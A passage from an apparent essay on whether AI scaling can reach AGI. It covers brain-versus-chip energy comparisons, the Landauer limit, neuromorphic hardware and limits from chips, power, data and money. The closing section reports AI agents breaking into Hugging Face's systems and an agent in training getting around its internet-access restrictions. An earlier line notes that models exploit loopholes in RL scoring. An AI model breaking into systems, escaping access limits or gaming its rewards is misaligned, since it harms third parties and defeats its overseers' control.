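Memory may be a bigger omission. Carlsmith warns that a computer with enough FLOP/s could still lack the memory to match a brain. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), a review from Argonne National Laboratory, estimates that the brain's synapses store 59 to 590 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of main memory, so holding that much would take 740 to 7,400 chips, which could draw 0.5 to 5 megawatts. Nobody knows whether AGI needs so much storage, but the ratio between brains and chips can change a thousandfold depending on which property of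 the brain the chips have to match.

### Energy to learn

A brain that uses 20 watts for 20 years consumes about 3.5 megawatt-hours (MWh). A hypothetical 300 MW computing cluster running for 100 days would consume 720,000 MWh, about 200,000 times as much. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 310,000 MWh, about 88,000 times the brain's total. The estimate relies on vague public statements by xAI, the model's developer, so it could be far off.

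The explanation for this gap depends on how much computation the brain does, though the gap's size does not. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain performs about 6 × 10^23 operations in 20 years. Grok 4's training took about 5 × 10^26, or 800 times as many, and used about 110 times as much energy per operation. On this estimate, most of the gap comes from the amount of computation, so better learning methods would help more than better chips. If the brain instead does 10^18 operations a second, it performs slightly more computation in 20 years than Grok 4's training did, and the whole gap comes from energy per operation. Critics who cite this exaflop figure are therefore giving evidence that the hardware is inefficient, rather than the learning method.

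The comparison also leaves out energy use on both sides. Grok 4's total covers only the final training run. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that final runs accounted for less than a quarter of research and development compute at each of three AI companies. The brain's total excludes the rest of the body, which a brain needs in order to learn. Counting the whole body, at about 100 watts, raises the human total to 17.5 MWh over 20 years and lowers the ratio of Grok 4's energy use to a person's to about 18,000.

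At a summit in India in February 2026, Sam Altman defended AI's electricity use by comparing it with the energy used to train a person. "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human," he said, citing 20 years of life and all the food a person eats in that time (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage*). The comparison has an obvious weakness, since people eat whether or not anyone wants to employ them. But a fair account of learning does have to include what a system needs in order to learn.

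Copying matters more, because a company can train a model once and run as many copies as its chips allow, while a medical school has to teach every doctor separately. If Grok 4 did work that would otherwise require educating 88,000 people, its training would have used no more energy than those people's brains used as they grew up. If a model took 310,000 MWh to train and had a billion users, about as many as ChatGPT had each week in June 2026, each user's share would be 310 watt-hours (Wh), enough to run a brain for 15 and a half hours.

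However, the copies all know the same things, whereas 88,000 people would know different things and continue to learn. Companies also replace their models often, and have to use much of the training energy again. So copying greatly weakens the argument based on the energy needed for learning, but that energy still matters.

Altman also wanted to count evolution, including the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived. If each person's brain used 20 watts for 30 years, the total energy would be enough to train Grok 4 about 1.7 million times. Evolution probably helps to explain why a child can learn from so few examples, but it isn't fair to count all of this energy toward the human mind alone. The human genome contains less than a gigabyte of information, so most of what those people learned either died with them or survived in culture. Much of that culture is in writing, which language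 models train on. If our ancestors' energy use counts as part of the energy needed to produce a human mind, much of it also counts toward the energy needed to produce a language model.

### Energy per completed task

Altman proposed comparing the energy a trained model uses to answer a question with the energy a person uses, and said that AI has "probably" already caught up. Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, makes it possible to check this roughly. Bahi collected 134 published estimates from 13 sources and adjusted them to cover the same equipment: the chips, the rest of the server, and overhead such as cooling. Converting three of the resulting figures into human working time gives:

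| Work | AI energy | Time a 20-watt brain could run | Time a 100-watt body could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | 1 minute | 12 seconds |
| Answer with long reasoning | 4.7 Wh | 14 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Task delegated to an agent | 150 Wh | 7.5 hours | 1.5 hours |

The AI uses less energy than a person's brain if the person would need longer than the time in the table to do equally good work. Few people could write a careful 300-word answer in a minute, so Altman's claim is plausible for chat. It remains plausible when a share of the energy used to develop the AI is included. Ostrovsky estimates that this brings the total for a message to a free chatbot to about 0.6 Wh, which a brain uses in less than two minutes.

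Olin-Ammentorp reaches a similar result using the speed of speech. People talk at about 200 words a minute, which at the brain's 20 watts is 6 joules a word. Twelve language models running on recent Nvidia chips used clearly less energy per word. The comparison is fairly generous to people because speech is the fastest form of human language, but it doesn't account for the quality of the words.

Brains and AI chips can be compared by the energy they use per correct answer on a test. AIME, an American mathematics competition, gives contestants three hours to answer 15 questions. A contestant's brain uses 60 Wh in that time, or 5 Wh per correct answer if the contestant gets 12 right. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that among open models that scored above 80% on AIME, chip energy per correct answer ranged from 1.5 to 50 Wh, which is 0.3 to 10 times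 as much as the contestant's brain used.

Energy use is hardest to estimate for agents. Bahi's figure of 150 Wh comes from a single heavy user, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather, who analyzed eight weeks of his own logs in The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*. His 1,138 prompts to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, led to more than 14,000 calls to the model, which processed 3.2 billion tokens. About 0.4% of these tokens were output, and about 96% came from the agent rereading its own earlier work at every step. Rereading uses much less energy per token than reading something new, but nobody outside the companies knows how much less. This is the main reason his estimate ranges from 60 to 290 Wh per prompt.

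Hausfather's agents used about 3 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a day, slightly more than the 2.4 kWh that a 100-watt human body uses. If the agents did as much useful work as Hausfather himself, they were about as energy-efficient as he was. His usage is far from typical, though. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, applied a similar method to his own logs and estimated 41 Wh for a median session, compared with Hausfather's 600 Wh. Hausfather's sessions involved about 17 times as many tokens, so the difference mostly reflects the amount of work done.

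These ratios will soon change. Google has reported that the energy used for its median text prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. A brain's power use won't fall, but people may give AI systems longer tasks as each step uses less energy.

### The Landauer limit and the cost of moving data

Physics sets a minimum energy for some kinds of computation. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much heat:

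E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

An H100 uses about 7 × 10^−13 joules per operation, which is 240 million times the theoretical minimum for erasing one bit. This comparison overstates the chip's distance from the limit, because multiplying two numbers on an ordinary chip erases many bits. If it erases 1,000, the chip uses about 240,000 times the minimum. The brain isn't close to the limit either. If it performs 10^15 operations a second, it uses 2 × 10^−14 joules per operation, or about seven million times the minimum for erasing one bit.

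Landauer's limit is also the basis of Carlsmith's third method. At body temperature, 20 watts can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If every useful operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't do more than 7 × 10^21 operations a second. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, and in principle a computer can calculate without erasing anything. But he thinks it unlikely that matching the brain would take more operations per second than this.

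Much of the energy that chips use above the limit goes into moving data. A chip has to charge a wire to send a bit, and a longer wire takes more energy. Brains largely avoid this energy use because a synapse both stores and applies the strength of a connection. A GPU keeps a model's parameters in separate memory and has to move them to the circuits that do the arithmetic.

A model with 10 billion parameters of one byte each takes up 10 gigabytes. An H100 must read every parameter from its main memory once for each new token, which takes about 3 milliseconds at about 3.3 terabytes a second. In that time it could do 3 × 10^12 operations, but producing one token takes only about 2 × 10^10. With a single user, the arithmetic circuits would therefore be idle more than 99% of the time.

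Companies get around this by batching, which means processing many users' requests together so that each trip to memory serves all of them. Olin-Ammentorp describes the effect with a simple formula, which can be rearranged as

energy per token = m + k/b

When a model processes b requests in a batch, each request uses k/b + m joules per token, where k is the energy needed to load the parameters and m is the energy for each request's own work. Suppose loading takes 1 joule and a request's own work takes 0.02 joules. A request processed alone uses 1.02 joules per token, while each request in a batch of 100 uses 0.03 joules, or 34 times less.

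Data centers depend on serving many users at once to keep energy use per word low. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) found that an agent working through tasks one at a time used 63 times as much energy per output token as a fully loaded system, partly because chips wasted energy sitting idle while the agent ran its tools. A brain is efficient with only one user, which matters for a battery-powered robot that must do its computing on board, but much less for a data center with millions of customers.

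### Neuromorphic hardware

Neuromorphic hardware imitates features of the nervous system to save energy. Many designs put memory next to the circuits that use it and communicate through brief pulses, called spikes, so that a unit uses little power when it isn't sending any. Neurons in the brain fire about 0.7 times a second on average.

NIST's Madhavan works on a related idea called race logic, which represents a number by when a signal arrives. To find the shortest route across a map, a race-logic circuit sends signals down every path at once. The first signal to reach the end has taken the shortest route, and the circuit stops the others to save energy. The method suits certain problems, such as finding paths through networks, but demonstrating it on those problems doesn't show that it could run a language model.

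The largest neuromorphic systems still have far fewer neurons than the brain and are far less efficient. Intel's Hala Point, announced in 2024, has up to 1.15 billion artificial neurons and draws up to 2,600 watts. The brain has about 86 billion neurons and uses about 20 watts. Hala Point can therefore use about 10,000 times as much power per neuron, although its neurons can also run faster than biological ones. The leading language models still run on GPUs and similar chips rather than neuromorphic hardware.

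Olin-Ammentorp thinks neuromorphic engineers should stop concentrating on making arithmetic more energy-efficient, because the mainstream industry is already catching up with the brain's efficiency. He estimates that the brain performs between 3.5 and 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule. Most of the 170 AI chips in a survey he cites fall below that range, but some that use 4-bit or 8-bit numbers approach or exceed its lower end. In his view, the larger opportunities are dense, cheap memory close to the circuits that use it, and hardware that can learn while in use.

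Some companies already sell chips that store a model's parameters close to the circuits that do the arithmetic. These chips mostly use a fast memory that needs six transistors per bit, so a large model may need many linked chips or extra memory outside them. If someone finds a much denser memory, conventional neural networks could probably use it too. Neuromorphic research might then make the present method more efficient instead of replacing it.

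### Dating AGI from the brain

Forecasters including Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil have also estimated when AGI will arrive by comparing the falling price of computation with estimates of how much computation the brain does. But a computer as powerful as a brain still needs the right software, and training a model takes far more computation than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that used about 10^10 operations to label a picture but 10^19, a billion times as many, to train.

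Ajeya Cotra, who later co-wrote METR's analysis of OpenAI's loss series, tried to include training in a 2020 draft report on "biological anchors". She was forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Such AI may not need to be AGI in every sense of the term. She first estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 algorithms, then projected when someone would be able and willing to pay for it as hardware got cheaper, algorithms improved and budgets grew.

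The biological anchors were different ways to make the first estimate. One used the computation a brain does as a person grows up, about 10^24 FLOP. Another used all the computation that nervous systems did during evolution, about 10^41 FLOP. For several others, Cotra assumed a neural network that does about as much computation per second as a brain, and used scaling trends to estimate how much training it would need. She then weighted the anchors and arrived at a median date of about 2050.

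The method assumed that enough training computation would produce the necessary abilities, so it can't be independent evidence that scaling is sufficient. Its results also depended heavily on how the anchors were weighted, since they differ by a factor of 10^17. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that brains and computers use resources too differently for such comparisons to work. He asked mockingly whether AGI would arrive once engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts.

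Nobody can yet say whether the forecast was right, but there is already evidence about some parts of it. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much computation as the childhood anchor, and by most definitions Grok 4 wasn't AGI. So either that anchor is too low for present methods, or the brain does more computation than Cotra and Carlsmith supposed.

Cotra's assumptions about algorithmic progress look too cautious. She expected the computation needed for a given result to halve every two to three years, but Epoch AI later found that it halved about every eight months. Over six years, halving every two and a half years reduces the computation needed by a factor of about 5, and halving every eight months reduces it by a factor of about 500. In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that a system able to automate AI research would be enough.

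### What inefficiency can show

An inefficient method can still work. Airplanes use far more energy than birds, but they carry hundreds of people across oceans. Whether inefficiency stops AI from reaching AGI depends on how inefficient the AI is and how much the energy costs.

At 10 cents per kWh, a computer that used a thousand times as much power as a brain would cost $2 an hour in electricity, which is less than most workers earn. One that used a million times as much would cost $2,000 an hour, and hardly anyone would pay that much for its work. Current systems use far less electricity than that for the tasks they can do. Even if a delegated agent task uses 150 Wh, the electricity costs about 1.5 cents. At the same price per kWh, electricity accounts for about $31 million of the $490 million that Epoch AI estimates it cost to train Grok 4. Most of the rest is for hardware.

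The brain is better evidence against the claim that AGI requires enormous computing power. It shows that 20 watts is enough for general intelligence, given the right structure and a suitable education. Unless brains do something that no computer can imitate, a much more efficient method probably exists, and someone might find it before the current one produces AGI. But even if such a method exists, researchers still have to work out how to build it, and they may need large computers to do so.

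Energy inefficiency matters most if current methods would need vastly more computation to reach AGI. At the same efficiency, a training run with a million times as much computation as Grok 4's would use more electricity than the world now generates in a year.

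## Whether chips, power, data and money allow further scaling

Even if enough computing power would produce AGI, companies may run out of chips, electricity, training data or money first. Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI who specializes in running models efficiently, thinks they are close to that point. He accepts that scaling improves models. But in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, an essay from December 2025, he argues that it will soon become physically infeasible:

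1. Computers have to move data as well as calculate, and faster arithmetic doesn't save the time and energy that moving it takes.
2. Steady progress takes exponentially growing resources.
3. Better GPUs, the chips that most AI runs on, used to supply much of that growth, but their performance per dollar peaked around 2018.
4. Companies therefore have "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left".

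Dan Fu replied the same month. He leads work at the cloud company Together AI on kernels, the low-level programs that run a model's calculations on a chip. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), his main points about hardware are that companies use their existing chips poorly and that current models do not yet reflect the newest chips.

Dettmers also says that AGI must be able to do physical work, and he expects robots to have little impact. If AGI is defined by cognitive work alone, that part of his case doesn't apply, but his argument about hardware still does.

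### Idle chips

An example from Dettmers's older hardware guide, *Which GPU(s) to Get for Deep Learning* (2023), shows how moving data limits a chip's speed. To multiply two small grids of numbers, 32 by 32, a chip spends 200 clock cycles fetching the numbers, 34 passing them to the arithmetic circuits and 1 multiplying them. If the arithmetic took no time, the job would still need 234 cycles instead of 235. Real programs use much larger grids and fetch the next numbers while working on the current ones, which hides much of the delay. Even so, Dettmers estimated that when training a model the size of GPT-3, the circuits did only 45–65% of the work they could have done. Adding more memory to the chip has limited benefit, because in a larger memory the data is farther away on average and takes longer to arrive.

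Fu sees the idle time as spare capacity. By his figures, recent training runs such as DeepSeek-V3's often reach only about 20% of the chips' theoretical maximum, and inference often reaches less than 10%. The drop from Dettmers's 45–65% may partly reflect different models and ways of measuring, but it would also fit with arithmetic speeding up faster than memory. Both men can cite the unused capacity to support their views because they disagree about how much of it better software can recover.

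Using the spare capacity would give companies only a limited, one-time gain. Raising utilization from 20% to 40% would double the useful compute, and full utilization, which is unrealistic, would multiply it by five. If training compute grows fourfold a year, doubling it equals six months of growth and multiplying it by five equals 14 months.

### Whether GPUs have stopped improving

Dettmers attributes the progress of GPUs since 2018 to one-off features. These include circuits built to multiply grids of numbers, faster memory, and arithmetic on shorter numbers, first 16 bits long, then 8 and then 4. He thinks few such features remain. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values and a 2-bit number only four, so engineers can't keep halving the length.

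Genewein and colleagues collected estimates that seem to contradict him, in which compute per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, a dollar would have bought about 17 times as much compute in 2025 as in 2018. Both can be right if much of the improvement came from the features he lists. Smaller transistors and shorter numbers both help a company training a model, but the gains from shorter numbers will run out sooner.

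Lower-precision arithmetic can still speed up training. Fu lists training with 4-bit numbers among the gains still to come, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips do 4-bit arithmetic about four times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. Dettmers had already counted 4-bit arithmetic as the last item on his list, although most of its benefit to training was still to come.

Other work supports a milder version of his claim. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* says that the density of transistors on the best chips is still growing exponentially, but that density at the best available price stagnated more than a decade ago. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* uses data on chips from 2006 to 2021 to forecast that GPUs of the present type will stop improving between 2027 and 2035, after reaching between 10^14 and 10^15 FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic. An H100 does about 6.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s at that precision,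 so the forecast leaves room for chips 1.5 to 15 times as fast.

Dettmers's second premise is a broader version of Ord's complaint about diminishing returns. He explains diminishing returns in research by arguing that ideas in a mature field overlap, so a new one mostly refines an old one. He also considers the transformer design of language models close to physically optimal. If he is right, progress in methods should be slowing. There was no sign of that in 2026, when the loss of OpenAI's models fell about seven times as fast as before.

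### The first year of the deadline

Dettmers's deadline falls between December 2026 and December 2027. In the essay, he says that Google's Gemini might be a sign of a plateau in AI progress. Fu replied that models are a "lagging indicator", because companies had trained them on older hardware and had hardly used clusters of more than 100,000 of the latest chips.

The performance of 2026 models supports Fu's view. The best score on Epoch AI's index was about 155 around the time Dettmers wrote and 167 the following September, so the predicted plateau did not occur. Dettmers had also written that the improvements from scaling in 2025 were unimpressive and that those in 2026 and 2027 would need to be larger. By most measures, progress was faster in 2026 than in 2025.

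However, better models don't prove that scaling continued to work. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used far less training compute than Grok 4 had the year before. This fits another of Dettmers's warnings, that hardware becomes "a liability and not an asset" if research and software bring larger gains than scale. The deadline for his claim about physical limits is a year away, but so far companies have kept building larger sites, and the largest has passed one gigawatt.

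### A forecast from 2024

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published in August 2024, examined whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year. That is faster than mobile phone use (twofold a year) or human genome sequencing (3.3-fold) grew at their peaks. The study covered power, chip manufacturing, data and the "latency wall", a limit on training speed caused by unavoidable delays within a run. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, would probably be possible by 2030. It forecast that power would become the first constraint, followed by chip production.

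A year later, training compute was growing as forecast. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Fourfold annual growth from then gives about 5 × 10^26 FLOP by July 2025, which is Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. At the same rate, compute would grow another 400-fold, to 2 × 10^29 FLOP, in 4.3 years, by late 2029. The largest run should have reached about 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026, but the forecast has been harder to check since Grok 4 because companies rarely disclose how much compute they use.

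Chip sales have grown more slowly than the forecast's fourfold rate for training. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has increased about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. A company can enlarge its biggest run faster if it buys a larger share of the world's chips or trains for longer. Over four years, though, fourfold growth multiplies compute by 256 and 2.5-fold growth by 39. The biggest run's share of the world's chip time would have to grow more than sixfold, which is possible, but the share can't keep growing at that rate for long.

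Power is the first constraint, as a rough calculation shows. An H100 running for 100 days at 40% of full speed does about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP, so a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would take 58 million of them. With the overheads that Epoch AI assumed for Grok 4, the chips would draw about 74 GW. Chips four times as efficient, running for 300 days, would need about 6 GW, roughly six times the capacity of the largest site today. Splitting the run among several sites would help, but they would need very fast connections.

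Epoch AI's view had changed little by the time of its later report, *AI in 2030*, which forecasts that exponential growth in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy will continue until 2030. Epoch AI considers the most credible reasons for a change to be a shift in investor sentiment or regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of much AI research, which could speed progress up.

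### Electricity

*AI is going to run out of power* (Horton, 2026) begins with a projection that US AI data centers will grow from 5 GW in 2025 to 50 GW by 2030. At the same growth rate, they would reach 500 GW by 2035. Running nonstop, they would then use about 4,400 TWh of electricity a year, more than all US customers now buy.

The starting figure of 5 GW is an estimate, and Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* assumes that the United States keeps half of the world's AI capacity. It also notes that AI companies split their power roughly equally between training, experiments and inference. If that split continued, US companies would have about 17 GW for training in 2030, and a 6 GW run would use more than a third of it.

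Equipment may be harder to get than fuel. Buyers now commonly wait more than five years for large gas turbines, and recent orders for high-voltage transformers, which step voltage up or down between the grid and a large site, have taken as long. Horton cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that only a third of the 12 GW of US data center campuses planned for that year was under construction. Musk's company says it built its first Colossus site in 122 days by using portable gas turbines instead of waiting for the grid, but these turbines now take longer to get because other companies also want them. Data centers also face political opposition. New York State has imposed a moratorium on new ones, and two members of Congress have proposed a federal moratorium for sites above 20 MW.

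Some people in the energy industry think private networks of solar panels and batteries can avoid the wait. Horton, who worked in the UK government's energy department for eight years, agrees that this could supply a 100 MW data center. She doubts it would work for a site of a gigawatt or more, because a private network that large also needs high-voltage transformers.

AI companies can afford to pay more. Electricity was a small part of the cost of training Grok 4, so even triple the price would not have been prohibitive. But paying more doesn't shorten a five-year queue until someone builds another factory, and the last boom gave manufacturers reason to be wary of expanding. Utilities and power companies added more than 200 GW of US power plants between 2000 and 2005, and then demand for new plants collapsed. By 2005, ABB, one of the largest transformer makers, was closing plants and cutting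 a tenth of its transformer staff.

*Thoughts on the AI buildout* argues that such factories, at their usual profit margins, are worth building only if AI demand lasts for 10 to 30 years. An AI company that wants the equipment sooner might have to take on some of the risk that demand won't last, such as by paying in advance for several years of output. Horton thinks companies would have to start investing much more in energy now to keep growing smoothly into the 2030s.

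### Chips and the connections between them

Chip supply is still growing quickly. Broadcom, which makes Google's TPU AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second, by Epoch AI's count. Because the newer chips are more powerful, the total computing power shipped doubled, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. If it grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach about 31 million H100 equivalents a quarter by late 2029. Two quarters' shipments would then supply the 58 million in the calculation above, although Google and its customers would want many of the chips for other work.

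Memory is a separate constraint. AI chips rely on high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor. Dettmers names it as one of the few parts that can still improve, but he expects it to improve only as fast as new versions can be developed, manufactured and tested. He doubts that even a superintelligent AI could speed up this process much.

Connecting more chips also brings smaller and smaller gains. Training proceeds in steps, and in each step the chips must exchange results before continuing. Doubling the number of chips halves the arithmetic each one does in a step, but it doesn't halve the time the results take to travel, so beyond some number, the chips spend most of their time waiting. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of an Epoch AI paper, this problem starts at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP with current hardware, or about 40 times the compute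 used to train Grok 4. Further growth stops at the latency wall, at about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, or about 40,000 times Grok 4's compute. Processing more text in each step postpones the problem, because the model then needs fewer steps.

### Training data

At the Chinchilla ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use about 8 × 10^14 tokens, about eight times as many as the largest training sets seem to contain. The skeptic in Patel's 2023 essay was considering a much larger run and put the shortfall at 100,000-fold. He expected repeated passes over the same text, more efficient algorithms and training on images and video to help, but only as one-off improvements. *Slowdown After 2028* projects that natural text will run out and growth in compute will slow at about the same time, between 2027 and 2029.

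Companies can make more data with AI, and Dettmers himself has shown a cheap way to do it. *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (Dettmers, 2026) describes a method that his small team developed with 32 GPUs, later 96. A common way to make training data for coding agents is to insert a bug into a working program and ask a model to fix it. Dettmers's team instead picked a random function in a working program and told a model that there was a bug somewhere downstream of it, without inserting one. The model usually found something to improve anyway, such as a missing check or inaccurate documentation.

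The team then had the model write a bug report describing the change and make the change again from that report. They compared the two versions as a rough test of quality, without running the program's tests. This data and a few days of GPU time were enough to train a 32-billion-parameter model that, on a particular private codebase, matched or beat the "teacher" model that generated the data.

This is impressive, but it addresses a different shortage from the one frontier companies face. The method mainly transfers skill from a capable teacher model to a smaller model that specializes in one codebase. A company that already has the best model has no better teacher to learn from, so it needs another source of information about which answers are right.

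Companies can use compute to make up for missing text by training models in reinforcement learning environments. An environment is a simulated task, such as fixing a program or playing a game, together with software that scores the result. Each attempt produces new training data. Ord points out in *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord* that this works only for abilities with verifiable rewards. Someone also has to build the environments, and if the scoring software has a loophole, the model will learn to exploit it.

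*Slowdown After 2028* raises the possibility that current RL mostly brings out abilities the model already acquired in pretraining. If a base model solves a problem in one attempt out of a thousand, RL that raises this to 900 is very useful, but it could not have begun without the rare success. If RL always works this way, new abilities have to come from pretraining, and developers will again need more text. Nobody has settled how far this is true. The sharp fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss suggests that a shortage of text had not stopped progress by 2026, but the company measured that loss on code, which is among the easiest kinds of data to generate and check.

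### Money

In April 2025, Epoch AI projected that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 2 million chips and 9 GW of power and would cost $200 billion, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. That cost no longer looks extraordinary, since it is less than a third of the $725 billion that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend on capital projects in 2026.

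However, spending can't keep rising at the recent rate for long. The four companies' plans for 2026 were about 75% above their 2025 spending. Four more years of such growth would take their annual spending to about $6.8 trillion, more than a fifth of current US GDP. Investors would fund this only if AI were earning a great deal by then. If spending leveled off, compute would grow only as fast as hardware became cheaper, by a factor of perhaps 1.4 or 1.5 a year.

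Investors might also lose interest before companies reach any physical limit. Dettmers argues that the large laboratories' data centers are valuable partly because of their size, since serving a big model cheaply takes many chips and enough users to keep them busy. He thinks better software could let small companies run a 300-billion-parameter model just as efficiently. If open models were also good enough for most customers, the largest companies would struggle to earn back what they had spent.

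OpenAI's experience with GPT-4.5 shows that a company may not want to keep its largest model. Lockwood (2026), a former designer of AI supercomputers at Microsoft, recounts in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* that OpenAI released the model in February 2025, announced its retirement two months later and shut it down in July. A company that decides smaller models are a better business may stop enlarging its training runs even if it has the chips and power to continue.

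### A ceiling or slower growth

The shortages of 2026, such as five-year waits for equipment, delay scaling but don't permanently cap compute. Permanent limits do exist. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* predicts that software, chip technology and chip production will all eventually reach physical limits, but adds that progress could slow long before then. It also describes how growth could instead speed up until it approached those limits, if AI designed better chips and robots built more of them.

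Slower growth can still cause a long delay. If compute grows fivefold a year, a further thousandfold increase takes

ln(1,000)/ln(5) ≈ 4.3 years

If growth falls to twofold a year, the same increase takes about 10 years. Better algorithms shorten both periods because they achieve the same result with fewer operations. The table shows how long "effective compute" (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) takes to grow a thousandfold. In one column, algorithmic efficiency keeps growing threefold a year. In the last, it grows threefold a year when compute grows fivefold, and slows in proportion to compute growth.

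| Annual growth in compute | 1,000 times the compute | 1,000 times the effective compute, algorithms at full pace | 1,000 times the effective compute, algorithms slow too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 4.3 years | 2.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 2-fold | 10.0 years | 3.9 years | 5.9 years |
| 1.4-fold | 20.5 years | 4.8 years | 12.2 years |

*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* takes the optimistic view that effective compute would grow tenfold every 1.6 years even if AI investment stayed constant as a share of the economy, because algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.4-fold. But researchers find better algorithms partly by running large experiments, so a shortage of chips would probably slow algorithmic progress too. In the table, this raises the wait with 1.4-fold growth from about five years to twelve. The effect of a slowdown on progress therefore depends heavily on how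 much research can achieve with a limited supply of chips.

### What a slowdown would do to forecasts

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that better algorithms depend on investment in compute. METR's time horizon and training compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. From this pattern and their assumption, they derive that growth in the time horizon must be proportional to growth in compute. If OpenAI's compute grows as the company projects, they estimate that AI will reach a one-month time horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extrapolation of the trend suggests.

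On a logarithmic scale, growth of twofold a year is 43% as fast as fivefold growth. Under the same rule, the time horizon in the example above would double about every nine months instead of every four. Going from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours would then take two years and seven months instead of a little over a year.

Events since then have cast some doubt on the rule. The time horizon has doubled faster since 2024 than before, and METR attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI assistance rather than to faster growth in training compute. Whitfill and colleagues' model rules out self-reinforcing progress through software alone, so the delays they project may be too long if AI assistance keeps increasing. However, a shortage of chips would limit that assistance too.

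Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". In early 2026, he thought RL could still be scaled up, and that time horizons might keep rising partly because companies were spending more on inference. A large amount of new compute was also about to arrive. The rapid progress of 2026 is therefore consistent with his forecast and does little to test it.

*Slowdown After 2028* gives a more pessimistic forecast, in which training compute grows three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. An increase as large as that of the roughly six years after ChatGPT's release would then take 20 to 25 years. If the models of about 2030 still lacked some crucial ability that RL had not supplied, AGI might be decades away. Someone who expects scaling to produce AGI should therefore assign much of the probability to the years before the slowdown and spread the rest over a long period afterwards.

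### Pauses by choice

Companies can also stop training when they have the chips, power, data and money to continue. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused RL training for two weeks on models intended for release, Axios reported, and it kept its largest planned RL run on hold until late August. In September, after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier RL environments for several weeks. The same month, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to coordinate the pace of progress. Horton considers an agreed slowdown as one of the possible futures for the 2030s.

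Pauses of this length have little effect on the long-term trend. If training compute grows fourfold a year, it grows by about 5% in two weeks. A pause of several years would matter much more. Unlike a power shortage, however, it would let companies keep building data centers and buying chips unless an agreement also limited construction, so the first training runs after the pause could be much larger than the last ones before it.
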